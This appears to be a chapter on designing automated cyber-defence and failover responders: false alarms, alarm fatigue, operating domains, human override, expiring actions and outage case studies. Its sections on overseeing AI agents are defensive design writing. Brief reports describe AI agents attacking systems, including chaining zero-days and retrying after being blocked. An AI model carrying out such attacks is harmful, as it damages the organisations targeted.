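Automation bias makes people trust a machine too much. Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). About 87% of the alarms in intensive care needed no action, as did 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so part of the delay may come from nurses being busier when there are more alarms.

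In a 1995 laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton told participants that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms would be true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*). About nine in ten participants responded to roughly that share of alarms. If an analyst did the same with a detector that was right in only 1% of its alarms, and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, they would respond to one alarm in 100 and miss 99% of the attacks it flagged.

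Some of this is rational, because nobody can investigate 1,000 false alarms a day. It does harm when people stop looking for the differences that separate true alarms from false ones.

### When people do catch errors

The Kenwood reviewers show that people can catch a detector's mistakes quickly. Omnilert's staff removed 96% of what the software flagged, though we can't tell from this figure whether they removed any real guns. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

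This fits the cases above. Most adults can tell fairly well whether a boy in a picture is holding a gun, and the school officials could see the picture. Grading a mammogram is difficult, so an unsure radiologist has more reason to defer to the AI. A security analyst who receives only a language model's summary is in a worse position than either, because any mistake in the summary is also in the only evidence the analyst has. People can also make the first mistake themselves, as Cloudflare's staff did when they took an internal error for an attack.

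The value of human review also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 980 are right. Someone who approves everything makes 20 mistakes. A reviewer who judges 95% of both right and wrong actions correctly catches 19 of the 20 wrong ones but also blocks 49 right ones, making 50 mistakes in total. The review is still worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as blocking a right one. But a manager who counts only mistakes will conclude that the reviewer is making things worse, and the reviewer may learn to approve everything.

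Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can keep them thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants relied less on wrong AI advice under these measures than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. They also liked the measures less, and a security team with hundreds of cases waiting would probably dislike them more.

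Adding more reviewers helps only if each of them checks the alert carefully. At Kenwood, relying on each other's checks may have made the reviewers a little less careful. Omnilert's staff may have forwarded the picture because they expected the school system to look at it again, and the principal may have taken the alert more seriously because it had already passed a human check.

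## Deciding which actions may be automatic

Designers have to set limits on an automated responder before the alarm goes off. For the server in the migration example, they must decide how much evidence justifies an action, whether planned work could explain the alarm, which machines the system may act on, and how drastic the action may be.

### Independent confirmation

A common safeguard is to wait until a second detector agrees. Suppose three detectors monitor the same server, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong about the same event is

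3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If a tenth of each detector's false alarms have a shared cause, such as a migration, that sets off all three, voting can't remove those errors, which affect 0.1% of events. The other errors, 0.9% per detector, add about 0.02% after voting. The total is about 0.12%, four times as high as with independent detectors.

| Detectors that must agree | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if a tenth share a cause | Attacks caught, if each detector independently catches 90% |
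|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 99% |

If a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a shared cause, adding detectors cannot bring the combined false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that share falls to a hundredth, requiring two of three detectors to agree lowers the rate to 0.04%. Using different data sources therefore helps more than adding copies of a model. Three copies that read file activity will all flag the migration, while a detector that reads network connections will usually make different mistakes.

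It can be hard to tell whether two signals are independent. Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before the system isolates a server. The number of renamed files and the number of rewritten files wouldn't qualify, because a migration can raise both. Decoy files, which security teams plant and no employee has a reason to open, may not help either, since a bulk migration would probably rename them too. A connection to an address that a ransomware gang is known to use would be much better evidence.

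In industrial plants, the second source can be a different instrument. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners, suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against vibration sensors, temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

Confirmation delays the response, because the system has to wait for the slower detector. It also misses attacks that show up in only one data source. And it doesn't solve the base-rate problem. With ten attacks among a million events a day, requiring alarms from two of three detectors would still produce about 300 false alarms if the errors were independent and 1,240 with the shared cause, so at most 3% of alarms would be true.

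### Checking for planned work

The most useful second source in the migration example is the company's change calendar. If the responder checks it before acting, it can find the ticket and leave the server alone.

The designers also have to choose what the system does when the calendar is wrong or unavailable. Kang and colleagues would have the system recommend containment instead of carrying it out automatically whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. That prevents the system from treating a missing record as proof that nobody planned a change. But a broken ticketing system then also stops the automatic response, and an attacker may be able to break it or file a false ticket.

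Matching tickets narrowly reduces this risk. If a ticket covers moving files on one server on Tuesday night, the system shouldn't use it to excuse renaming on another server or by an account not involved in the move. Even when the ticket matches, the system can still send the alarm to a person, because attackers can strike during a migration.

Some legitimate work never gets a ticket. Ghantasala and colleagues give the example of a finance team that uses unusual applications at unusual hours at the end of each quarter. In their design, alarms that experts dismiss as harmless become training examples for a category called "expected". The system records later events in this category without acting on them and includes them in periodic reports. Ghantasala and colleagues warn that this feedback loop can reinforce mistakes if experts dismiss a real attack. Neither a calendar nor an "expected"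 category will cover an unplanned failover, which is when false alarms tend to arrive together.

### SecODD's operating domain

Makers of driverless cars specify an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. *SecODD* applies the same idea to automated cyber defence. Its domain is a set of permitted combinations of four things: the asset, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the action. In symbols,

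domain ⊆ A × T × D × P

where A stands for assets, T for times, D for data and P for permitted responses. The whole combination has to be in the set. A system might be allowed to isolate a test computer on a normal afternoon but not during a migration.

Kang and colleagues give an example of what a company might declare:

| Dimension | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test computers and accounts | Customer-facing services, administrative roles on live systems |
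| Times | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow down, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policies that affect several customers |

Outside the domain, the system may still be able to act with permission. Isolating a customer-facing service, for instance, requires two approvals.

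The framework also has four control states, which determine how much the system may do by itself:

- Advice: the system proposes an action and a person approves it.
- Reversible automation: the system acts alone, but only if operators can undo the action within a set time. An example is a quarantine of one machine that they can lift within minutes.
- High-impact automation: the system takes a more serious action that people authorised in advance, and they must review it afterwards.
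- Halt: operators suspend the system and reduce its permissions to a minimum.

Kang and colleagues define an override probability to measure whether human oversight works. It is the chance that a qualified person can stop an action within a set time, given the control state and the moment. A company would estimate it from logs of how quickly staff acknowledged alarms, tests of the override channel and on-call records. If staff stop the action in time in 45 of 50 drills, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. But if all the drills took place on weekday afternoons, the estimate may not apply at 3 am or on an afternoon when the review queue is half an hour long.

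In the example audit of the migration scenario, the agent's response was outside the domain because the change information was missing. The logs, the speed of human intervention and the rollback all passed, but customers would still have lost the service for a while. Besides the fallback to advice and the two independent signs, Kang and colleagues propose suspending the agent's authority to act after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical machine.

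The scenario also shows how hard it is to classify actions. The paper places the agent in the reversible state, but the agent froze the server's service account, a kind of action the paper lists under high-impact automation. The server also supported a customer-facing service, which the example domain always excludes. A company that strictly followed the example table would have required two approvals even without a migration.

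Exceptions create another weakness. The domain of automatic actions can expand temporarily during a severe incident, for example when there is a strong sign of ransomware and a fresh attestation (a recent proof that software or a machine is in its expected state). But harmless mass file renaming can also look like a strong sign of ransomware. If the same detector can both raise the alarm and unlock the exception, a false alarm may give the system permission to take more damaging actions, so the evidence for the exception should come from a source other than that detector.

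Kang and colleagues tested *SecODD* only by applying its rules to two invented scenarios to see which checks would pass or fail. They report neither measured override probabilities nor a reduction in outages, and they say the audit thresholds need calibration with data from real security teams. The framework is a sensible way to write down limits, but we don't know how often a company would keep its list of assets and migrations accurate enough for those limits to work.

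### Matching the action to the evidence

By the action threshold, a mild action needs less evidence than a drastic one, so a responder can have several levels of response. Here is one possible scale for the ransomware alarm:

| Action | Example | Harm if the alarm is false | Evidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Keep more detailed logs and save copies of files before they change | Extra storage | Any alarm |
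| Slow down | Limit how many files an account can change per minute | The migration finishes late | One reasonably precise detector |
| Isolate | Disconnect the server from the network | The service stops | Two independent sources and no planned work; for a customer-facing server, human approval as well |
| Revoke | Cancel every credential in the organisation | Nobody can log in, perhaps including the people who could fix it | Approval by two people |

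The scale of responses fails if the system escalates automatically whenever the alarm continues. A migration can keep triggering the alarm all night, so a persistent alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

Ghantasala and colleagues base a system's authority to act on how reliably it can classify the alarm. Their classifier assigns an event to a known category, such as password guessing, only if it passes two tests. The estimated probability must exceed a threshold set so that, say, 90% of accepted classifications are correct, and the event must resemble the classifier's training examples. They expect organisations to automate responses to well-understood, high-confidence categories, and to require approval for unclassified anomalies and for restrictions on access. The system can also just keep monitoring a suspicious device to gather more information.

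The design doesn't require approval to act on an unclassified anomaly if its anomaly score is very high. This seems risky because a harmless company-wide migration could also score very high. In a test on login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detector's AUC was 0.73, slightly below the 0.76 of simple baselines. When the researchers hid one type of attack at a time from the classifier, it flagged most examples of one type as unfamiliar but few examples of the others. The researchers don't claim that the system detects attacks better than existing methods, so these results don't support letting the score alone trigger a serious action.

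### Actions that expire

Operators should prefer actions they can reverse, but someone still has to notice the mistake and reverse it. An action with an expiry time ends without anyone stepping in. For example, the system might isolate a server for 15 minutes, then reconnect it unless somebody renews the isolation.

Suppose the outage costs $12,500 an hour and a person normally takes four hours to find the mistake. A false alarm then costs $50,000 if the isolation has no time limit, and about $3,100 if it expires after 15 minutes. This assumes that the service recovers as soon as the connection does, but at Railway, as we saw, undoing the command was only a small part of the recovery.

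Renewing the isolation should require a person's approval or evidence from a separate source. If the same detector can renew it and the migration is still running, the detector will probably repeat its mistake every 15 minutes. If isolation instead cuts the migration off from its files, the renaming stops, and the detector finds nothing wrong and lets the isolation expire. The migration then resumes, the alarm returns, and the server starts flapping between isolation and normal operation.

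If analysts are too busy to renew a server's isolation during a real attack, it may expire while the attacker still controls the server, letting the attack continue. A compromise is to replace the isolation with a milder restriction when it expires, so that the service returns but the server can't open connections to machines it has never contacted.

### What official guidance advises

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the NSA and seven other agencies from the United States and six allied countries published guidance on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, wastewater plants and factories. Their firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models can hallucinate.

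For AI more generally, they advise operators to limit active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Problems can get worse before the operators become aware of them, and AI may be too slow for some control tasks. Operators should also:

- find out how the system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives;
- test the system away from live equipment first;
- set performance limits below which control goes back to conventional automation or to people;
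- consider whether an established, simpler technology would do the job.

The agencies list false alarms as a risk because these alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, leading to further mistakes. They also warn that tighter coupling between actions increases the risk of cascading failure. Their example of a well-monitored system reads data from equipment and recommends maintenance, but cannot change anything.

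The advice still allows fast automatic shutdowns. A conventional safety system can quickly stop a chemical plant when the pressure passes a fixed limit, without a language model making the decision.

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote guidance on AI agents with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expand their autonomy gradually. Operators should classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. High-impact actions require human approval beforehand, and the designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

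ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve them when the stakes are high. As in the voting example, several agents that use the same model and read the same logs would add little protection. The agencies also want agents to stop and escalate when uncertain. That is good advice for a software agent that hasn't acted yet, but stopping can also do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco blackout. The agencies recommend expiry times for credentials and delegated permissions, but don't extend this to containment actions such as isolating a server.

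None of these points is binding. The guidance on industrial systems is voluntary and doesn't override existing legal obligations, so a plant's ordinary safety regulations still apply. The guidance on agents also consists of recommendations, and it mainly covers agents built on language models, although a fixed rule that isolates a server does the same damage as an agent that isolates it.

### The case for speed

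The main objection to all these checks is that attackers now move within minutes, so an approval may arrive after the damage is done. Microsoft makes this argument in its annual security report. The company found that AI lets attackers find credentials, move through a network and remove data in minutes instead of days, and concluded that defenders must invest in AI to keep up (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

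Other recent figures come from CrowdStrike (2026); *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026); *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant; and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

| What the figure measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From the first compromised machine to another one, in criminal intrusions | 29 minutes on average in 2025; 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
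| A complete attack by an AI agent on a decoy system at Amazon | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Columbus |
| From entry to data theft, in Unit 42's fastest cases | 72 minutes | Columbus |
| An intrusion at a company, run largely by AI agents | About 10 hours | Unit 42 |
| From the first break-in to the hand-over to a second criminal group | 22 seconds (median, 2025) | Kutscher |
| How long intruders stay before anyone detects them | 14 days (median, 2025) | Kutscher |

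An analyst who needs 10 to 20 minutes to review a serious alert can just about finish within the 29-minute average if the review starts at once. A half-hour queue makes that impossible, and nobody could review an alert in 27 seconds. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. The company had already recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

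Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. They come from companies that sell security products and services, and several describe only the fastest cases. The 22-second hand-over is short partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so ransomware doesn't necessarily follow 22 seconds later. The most important figure here is the median time before anyone noticed the intruder, which was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. Responding faster to alarms would have recovered little of that time.

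The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation, supports both sides. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws in its ticketing software. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent took full control of the server within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain it, according to Columbus. The first server was lost too quickly for any approval process to save it, and an automatic response to an alarm 19 minutes later would also have been too late. But an automatic restriction at that point might have limited what the attackers did over the next 28 hours.

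### Which actions can be fast

The objection is a good reason to act quickly, but the quick action can be easy to undo. For example, the system could limit how fast the suspicious account can change files during a 20-minute review.

| Speed allowed during the review | Damage by real ransomware, in minutes at full speed | Delay to a legitimate migration |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20 | None |
| Half | 10 | 10 minutes |
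| One fifth | 4 | 16 minutes |
| One twentieth | 1 | 19 minutes |
| Stopped | 0 | 20 minutes |

Limiting the speed to a twentieth of normal prevents 95% of the damage that a complete stop would. Customers can still read their files, and if the alarm was false, the migration finishes 19 minutes late. The system can therefore impose the limit within a second, on evidence far too weak to justify isolation. Other quick actions are saving a copy of the files, asking a user for a second proof of identity and blocking a single unknown address for an hour.

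A speed limit does little against an attack that needs only a few commands, such as the theft of a password. The system can respond to such an attack by temporarily stopping the server from connecting to machines it doesn't normally contact. This makes it harder for an intruder to spread, and existing customers keep their service. But during a failover, a server may urgently need a connection it has never used before, so the system should check for a failover before applying the restriction.

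These measures may gain only a little time. Columbus describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the defences blocked an AI agent's first attempt, and the agent tried another route 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords). A team that relies on mild automatic actions needs several of them ready and someone to start the review immediately.

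Kutscher advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a second group of attackers may be about to take over. That makes sense if the team responds by limiting the machine's connections and investigating it. If it disconnects every machine with a routine alert, it will mostly be acting on false alarms.

Attackers can also trigger a fast response on purpose. If a burst of failed logins makes the system revoke every credential in the company, an attacker who can't guess a single password can still lock out the whole staff. The attacker gains very little if the system only slows down logins from the addresses involved.

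## Limiting the spread, recovering and testing

Even with good rules about which actions may be automatic, a responder will sometimes act on a false alarm. Operators can limit the damage by capping how much the system may remove, and they can recover faster by making sure they can still reach the controls. They also have to test these safeguards, because emergency controls contain bugs.

### Floors

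A floor is a minimum number of components that stay in service however many alarms the detector raises. The ten servers can each carry 100 units of work and share a load of 700. With a floor of eight, health checks can remove only two servers, and the other eight run at 700/800, or 87.5% of capacity. At that load, about one health check in 12 fails even though the servers work. The system ignores those failures instead of removing a third and fourth server, which would bring down the rest.

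If the load before any removals is u, and the remaining servers must stay at or below a load of m, the system has to keep at least a share u/m of its servers. The right floor therefore depends on how busy they are:

| Load before any removals | Load per server at a floor of eight | Removals possible if the rest must stay at or below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 4 |
| 60% | 75% | 3 |
| 70% | 87.5% | 2 |
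| 80% | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 112.5% | 0 |

A floor that someone set on a quiet day can be useless on a busy one.

A floor can keep broken servers in service when the alarms are true. If three servers have really failed and the floor allows only two removals, the third still gets an eighth of the requests, and those requests fail. That is usually better than removing it and pushing the other seven to full load.

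Envoy, a widely used open-source program that distributes network traffic, has a rule of this kind. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that the software normally sends traffic only to available servers. If fewer than 50% are available, it first tries to shift traffic to backup groups. If those can't make up the difference, it ignores the health checks and sends traffic either to all servers or to none, depending on the configuration.

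Suppose the health checks have marked six of the ten servers as failed. If all six alarms were false, sending traffic to all ten servers brings the load on each back to 70% and ends the overload. If all six were true, 60% of requests fail, but the four working servers survive because they get 70 units each instead of 175. Sending traffic to no servers makes more sense for a service that tends to work completely or not at all. Amazon's load balancer also sends traffic to every server when too few are healthy, according to AWS's *Update health settings for your Application Load Balancer target group*.

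Envoy's default of 50% would take effect too late in this example, because five servers can't carry 700 units. The operator would have to raise it to about 80%.

A floor is harder to justify when the alarm concerns an intruder. If ransomware has reached four servers and the floor allows only two to be isolated, the attacker keeps access to the other two. When the system reaches the floor, it can call a person and apply a milder restriction to the remaining suspected servers, such as blocking connections to unfamiliar machines.

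### Limits on speed

A cap on how much a responder can remove in a given time gives people a chance to intervene. After its October 2025 outage, AWS promised such a cap on failover for each load balancer, which it called a "velocity control mechanism".

AWS gave no figure for the limit. If a system were allowed to remove at most one of the ten servers every ten minutes, the fourth, fatal removal would come half an hour after the first instead of within seconds. But Amazon's engineers took almost three hours from first detecting the load balancer problem to switching off failover, so limiting the rate of removal without also setting a minimum number of servers would only have postponed the damage.

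A limit on each load balancer also doesn't cover what other responders remove at the same time. In Amazon's outage, for example, failed health checks also led to the termination of instances that ran Lambda. One limit shared by all of a company's responders would cover both kinds of removal. Separate companies, such as the operators of the data centres in Virginia, have no shared limit, which is one reason to put rules about disconnection into grid standards.

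### Delays and separate thresholds

Envoy can also remove servers based on their answers to real requests. Under the default settings listed in Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)*, it removes a server after five errors in a row, for 30 seconds the first time, 60 the second and so on up to 300. It removes at most 10% of the servers, so a group of ten can lose only one this way.

Requiring several failures in a row filters out most chance errors. If a working server fails one check in 12, and the checks are independent, the chance of failing five in a row is about 1 in 250,000. The true chance is higher, since a server that is busy at one check is probably still busy at the next. Waiting for five failures also means that, with a check every ten seconds, a dead server can keep receiving traffic for most of a minute.

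The growing delay slows down flapping. If a server fails again as soon as it returns, a fixed delay of 30 seconds leads to 120 removals an hour, while Envoy's growing delays lead to 17. Envoy can also add a random delay so that traffic doesn't all return to a server at once. By default, though, a successful health check brings a server back early. If the checks alternate between success and failure, as they did at Amazon, this default could bring back the flapping.

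Another remedy is to use different thresholds for starting and ending an action, like a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) applies this to software tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks. A tool comes under closer monitoring when its trust score falls below 70, and regains full trust only when the score reaches 80 and the tool has gone 14 days without an anomaly. A score that fluctuates between 68 and 72 therefore changes the tool's status once instead of every few hours.

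Separate thresholds help less if the action changes the measurement. A server that the load balancer has removed receives no traffic, so it responds quickly and looks healthy at once, however low the lower threshold is. A delay or a gradual return of traffic works better in this case.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Floors and delays don't help much when a faulty data file reaches every copy of a detector at once, as happened in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage. The company had begun to change how it distributes such files when a similar weakness caused a second outage on 5 December. About 28% of the web traffic it carries failed for roughly 25 minutes.

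Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were enlarging a memory buffer so that its firewall could protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They released this change gradually, then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool then, so they turned it off. This second change reached the whole network within seconds.

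To turn it off, they used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The switch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The old version of Cloudflare's proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced. Because there were none, visitors got an error. The bug had gone unnoticed for years.

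Although the incident involved no false alarm or AI detector, it shows that an emergency switch can cause an outage even when engineers follow the standard procedure. Cloudflare believes the fixes it planned after November would have helped, but it had not finished them.

### Releasing changes in stages

Two weeks later the company announced a programme called "Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work. The company already released new software first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and its system automatically reversed a release if something looked wrong. Configuration changes, which include the data that detectors use, skipped these steps, and the programme was meant to close that gap (Cloudflare, 2025).

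Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the result, a new system called Snapstone that packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the effect and rolls the change back if the network's health gets worse. It can handle a data file like the one from November or an on/off setting like the one from December.

The benefit of a staged rollout depends on how small the first step is and how quickly monitoring detects a fault. Suppose a bad file breaks every request it touches, and the system notices after three minutes. If the file has gone everywhere, customers lose three minutes of service. If it has reached only 1% of traffic, the total loss equals 1.8 seconds of a full outage.

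Cloudflare has also started running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' programs, has a copy that serves only free customers and gets each change first, so these customers in effect test changes for everyone else. The most critical groups get changes later and more slowly. In one week, the company began more than 50 releases of Workers this way.

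Gradual release only catches faults that appear during the rollout. Microsoft's July defect stayed hidden until heavy traffic exposed it in November. Releasing in stages also delays urgent updates. If a bot detector gets new data an hour late, attackers have an extra hour. Cloudflare's change applies only to "most cases".

The monitoring can also raise false alarms. Cloudflare lets each team choose how many errors it tolerates, and says that a strict limit may cause false positives. A false positive usually only delays a release, so the action threshold is low and it makes sense to roll back on weak evidence. An urgent security fix is an exception, because rolling it back leaves the flaw open.

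On 20 February 2026, a faulty change disrupted the service that lets customers use their own internet addresses through Cloudflare. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the change was itself part of the Fail Small programme. Engineers were trying to replace the manual removal of customers' addresses with a safer automatic process. The impact seems to have been smaller than in the earlier outages.

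### Fail stale, fail open or fail closed

A component that can't read its data still has to do something with the next request. It can fail stale (use the last version that worked), fail open (let everything through) or fail closed (block everything). The right choice depends on what the component protects:

| Mode | Bot detector with an unreadable data file | Login system that can't load its list of permissions |
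|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | Scores requests with the previous file and misses some new bots | Uses yesterday's list, so someone dismissed this morning can still get in |
| Fail open | Lets all visitors and all bots through | Lets anyone in |
| Fail closed | Blocks all visitors and all bots | Locks everyone out, possibly including the engineers |

Cloudflare's products now fail stale where they can. Given a file like November's, the bot detector would reject it and keep using the old version. If there is no usable old version, whether a product fails open or closed depends on the product, and the bot detector fails open. Cloudflare expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system stopped the release.

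The action threshold also applies to the choice between failing open and failing closed, because failing closed means acting against every request. Suppose 30% of a shop's requests come from bots, serving a bot request costs the shop 1 cent, and turning away a real visitor costs 10 cents. Failing open then costs an average of 0.3 cents per request and failing closed costs 7 cents, so the detector should fail open. Suppose instead that only one login attempt in 10,000 is hostile, but letting it in causes $1 million of damage, while refusing a legitimate user costs $10. Failing open then costs an average of $100 per attempt and failing closed about $10, so access control should fail closed.

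Failing open is worse than these averages suggest if attackers can crash the login check on purpose. They can then time their attempts for when it lets everyone in, making the share of hostile attempts much higher than on an ordinary day.

A component also has to detect when its data are wrong. Amazon designed its Support Center to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. In the October 2025 outage, the account system responded, but with invalid data, and legitimate customers couldn't open or view support cases for almost three hours. Cloudflare's old proxy had a similar problem in November, when it produced scores of zero. A separate "no score" value would have made the problem visible.

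Monitoring companies face a related choice between waiting for late data and showing partial results. If half of a customer's servers haven't reported yet, a monitor that counts servers may raise a false alarm that half are down. Datadog used to avoid this by waiting for complete data. In March 2023 an automatic update disconnected 50–60% of its main computing nodes, and customers saw almost no data, according to *Failure is inevitable* (de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski). Datadog now tries to show partial results when they are accurate and to process the newest data first.

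### Switching off the automation

Operators need a way to stop an automated system that keeps acting on false alarms. Amazon's engineers ended the connection errors by disabling automatic failover for the load balancers. AWS also disabled the software that manages DynamoDB's addresses, worldwide, until it could fix the defect and add protection against incorrect updates.

The December outage at Cloudflare shows why operators should test the switch on every type of rule it might have to disable. They also need to plan who will watch for real failures while the automation is off. A narrower control helps, such as Datadog's, which lets operators override a single automatic failover if they think the detector is wrong, while the others keep running.

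### Repair tools that still work

Engineers can use a switch only if they can log in to reach it. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of its network can lock out the engineers who have to repair it. Before Fail Small, only a handful of people had emergency access, and that access covered few tools. The company has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services.

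Amazon ran into a similar dependency. Its engineers had traced the DynamoDB failure to the address records by 12:38 am, but they had to restore some internal tools before they could continue the repair. They restored those tools by 1:15 am.

Engineers can look for these loops in advance by listing what each repair tool needs, and what those things need in turn. Suppose the command that reconnects an isolated server requires a login, and the login service stores its accounts on that server. The list leads back to the isolated server, so the team needs another way to send the command. Datadog found such loops in the tools it uses to build software and to recover databases, and added manual ways around them. It also replaced its site-wide security certificate service with a separate copy for each cluster, so losing one copy no longer holds up every repair.

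Backup access gives attackers another way in. It should be separate from the normal login system but equally hard to break into, and every use should alert someone other than the user.

These paths can stop working without anyone noticing, because nobody needs them on a normal day. If each of 18 paths has a 2% chance of being broken, there is about a 30% chance that at least one is. Cloudflare ran exercises with small teams, then held a drill for its engineers on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 participants. The company gives no figures for how quickly they got access or what failed, so the drill shows that they practised but gives little evidence of how well it went.

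Datadog reports that serious incidents affecting customers' monitors fell by 30% over about two years. In its log product, the median time to relieve customers during incidents fell by 10%, and the 95th percentile, which reflects the longest incidents, fell by almost half. De Vesine and colleagues caution that such incidents are too rare and varied for averages to describe them fully. The company also changed many things at once, so we can't tell how much the emergency tools contributed.

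### Injecting false alarms

The most direct test is to trigger false alarms on purpose. Testers can mark a healthy server as failed, then record which further alarms follow, how much capacity the system loses and whether it recovers when they correct the false alarm. If 40 deliberate false alarms lead directly to 10 others, the branching ratio in that test is 0.25.

Tests need a realistic load. At 50% load, the ten servers survive four false removals, with the remaining six running at 83%, but at 70% load the same test brings them down. A system could therefore pass every test on a quiet Sunday and still fail on a busy afternoon. Testers should also inject several alarms at once, because alarms tend to arrive together in practice.

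Datadog's tests start from a written prediction of how a service should behave in a degraded condition, such as having too little capacity for its traffic. What caused the condition doesn't matter much, which is sensible because nobody can list every possible trigger. The tests run automatically, so they can catch a safeguard that stops working after a later change. AWS is building tests of its lease manager's recovery, for which its engineers had no procedure during the outage.

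### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a responder records the actions it would have taken without taking them. Engineers can then compare its decisions with what actually happened before letting it act. The Cloudflare tool that the engineers turned off in December did this for firewall rules, running new ones internally before customers could use them. Envoy lets operators move gradually from shadow mode to normal operation by setting the chance that it removes a suspicious server to 0%, then raising it slowly.

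Shadow mode's main weakness is that it hides the feedback. If the responder proposes to remove four of ten servers in a minute, all four stay in service and the other six never get busier, so the log shows four errors but not the collapse they could have caused. Engineers can partly correct for this by comparing the total proposed removals with the spare capacity.

Shadow mode may also miss the cases that matter. Railway's dry run before its February 2026 outage looked accurate, but the rules then shut down customers' databases. Engineers should keep a responder in shadow mode through at least one migration, one failover and one end of quarter, when false alarms are most likely.

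### Searching for loops with CSnake

Both kinds of test may miss a loop that needs an unusual combination of conditions. CSnake, the tool by Qian and colleagues, looks for such loops by joining the results of many small tests:

1. It scans a program for places where something could go wrong. It looks for errors that the code can raise, loops that could become slow, and functions that answer yes or no to a question such as whether a server's heartbeat is overdue.
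2. It picks one of these places and one of the program's existing tests, and injects a single fault. For a yes-or-no function, it reverses the answer. If the function checks a server's health, that amounts to an injected false alarm.
3. It runs the test five times with the fault and five times without. Any further fault that appears only with the injection counts as an effect.
4. It joins effects from different tests. If A causes B in one test and B causes C in another, it forms the chain A → B → C, provided the program reached B in a similar way both times.
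5. It searches for chains that return to their starting point, and groups those that are probably the same bug.

There are far too many combinations of possible faults and tests to try them all. HDFS, which stores files across many machines, has thousands of each. CSnake therefore runs about four tests per fault and prioritizes faults whose effects differ from test to test.

A loop in HBase, a database, shows why it helps to combine tests. HBase divides its tables into regions and assigns them to servers. In the first test, slow assignments caused errors on the servers. In the second, which used only three servers, such an error made the balancer's status check fail, because the balancer needs at least three working servers. In the third, reversing the check's result made HBase retry the assignments repeatedly. Together, these steps form a loop: overload causes errors, errors disable the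 balancer, and retries add to the overload. None of HBase's own tests had all the conditions for the loop.

Qian and colleagues tried CSnake on HBase, two versions of HDFS and two other systems, and found 15 new bugs. The developers have confirmed five and fixed two. Injecting a single fault and checking whether it led to the same fault again would have missed 11 of the 15. Seven of the loops included a reversed yes-or-no answer.

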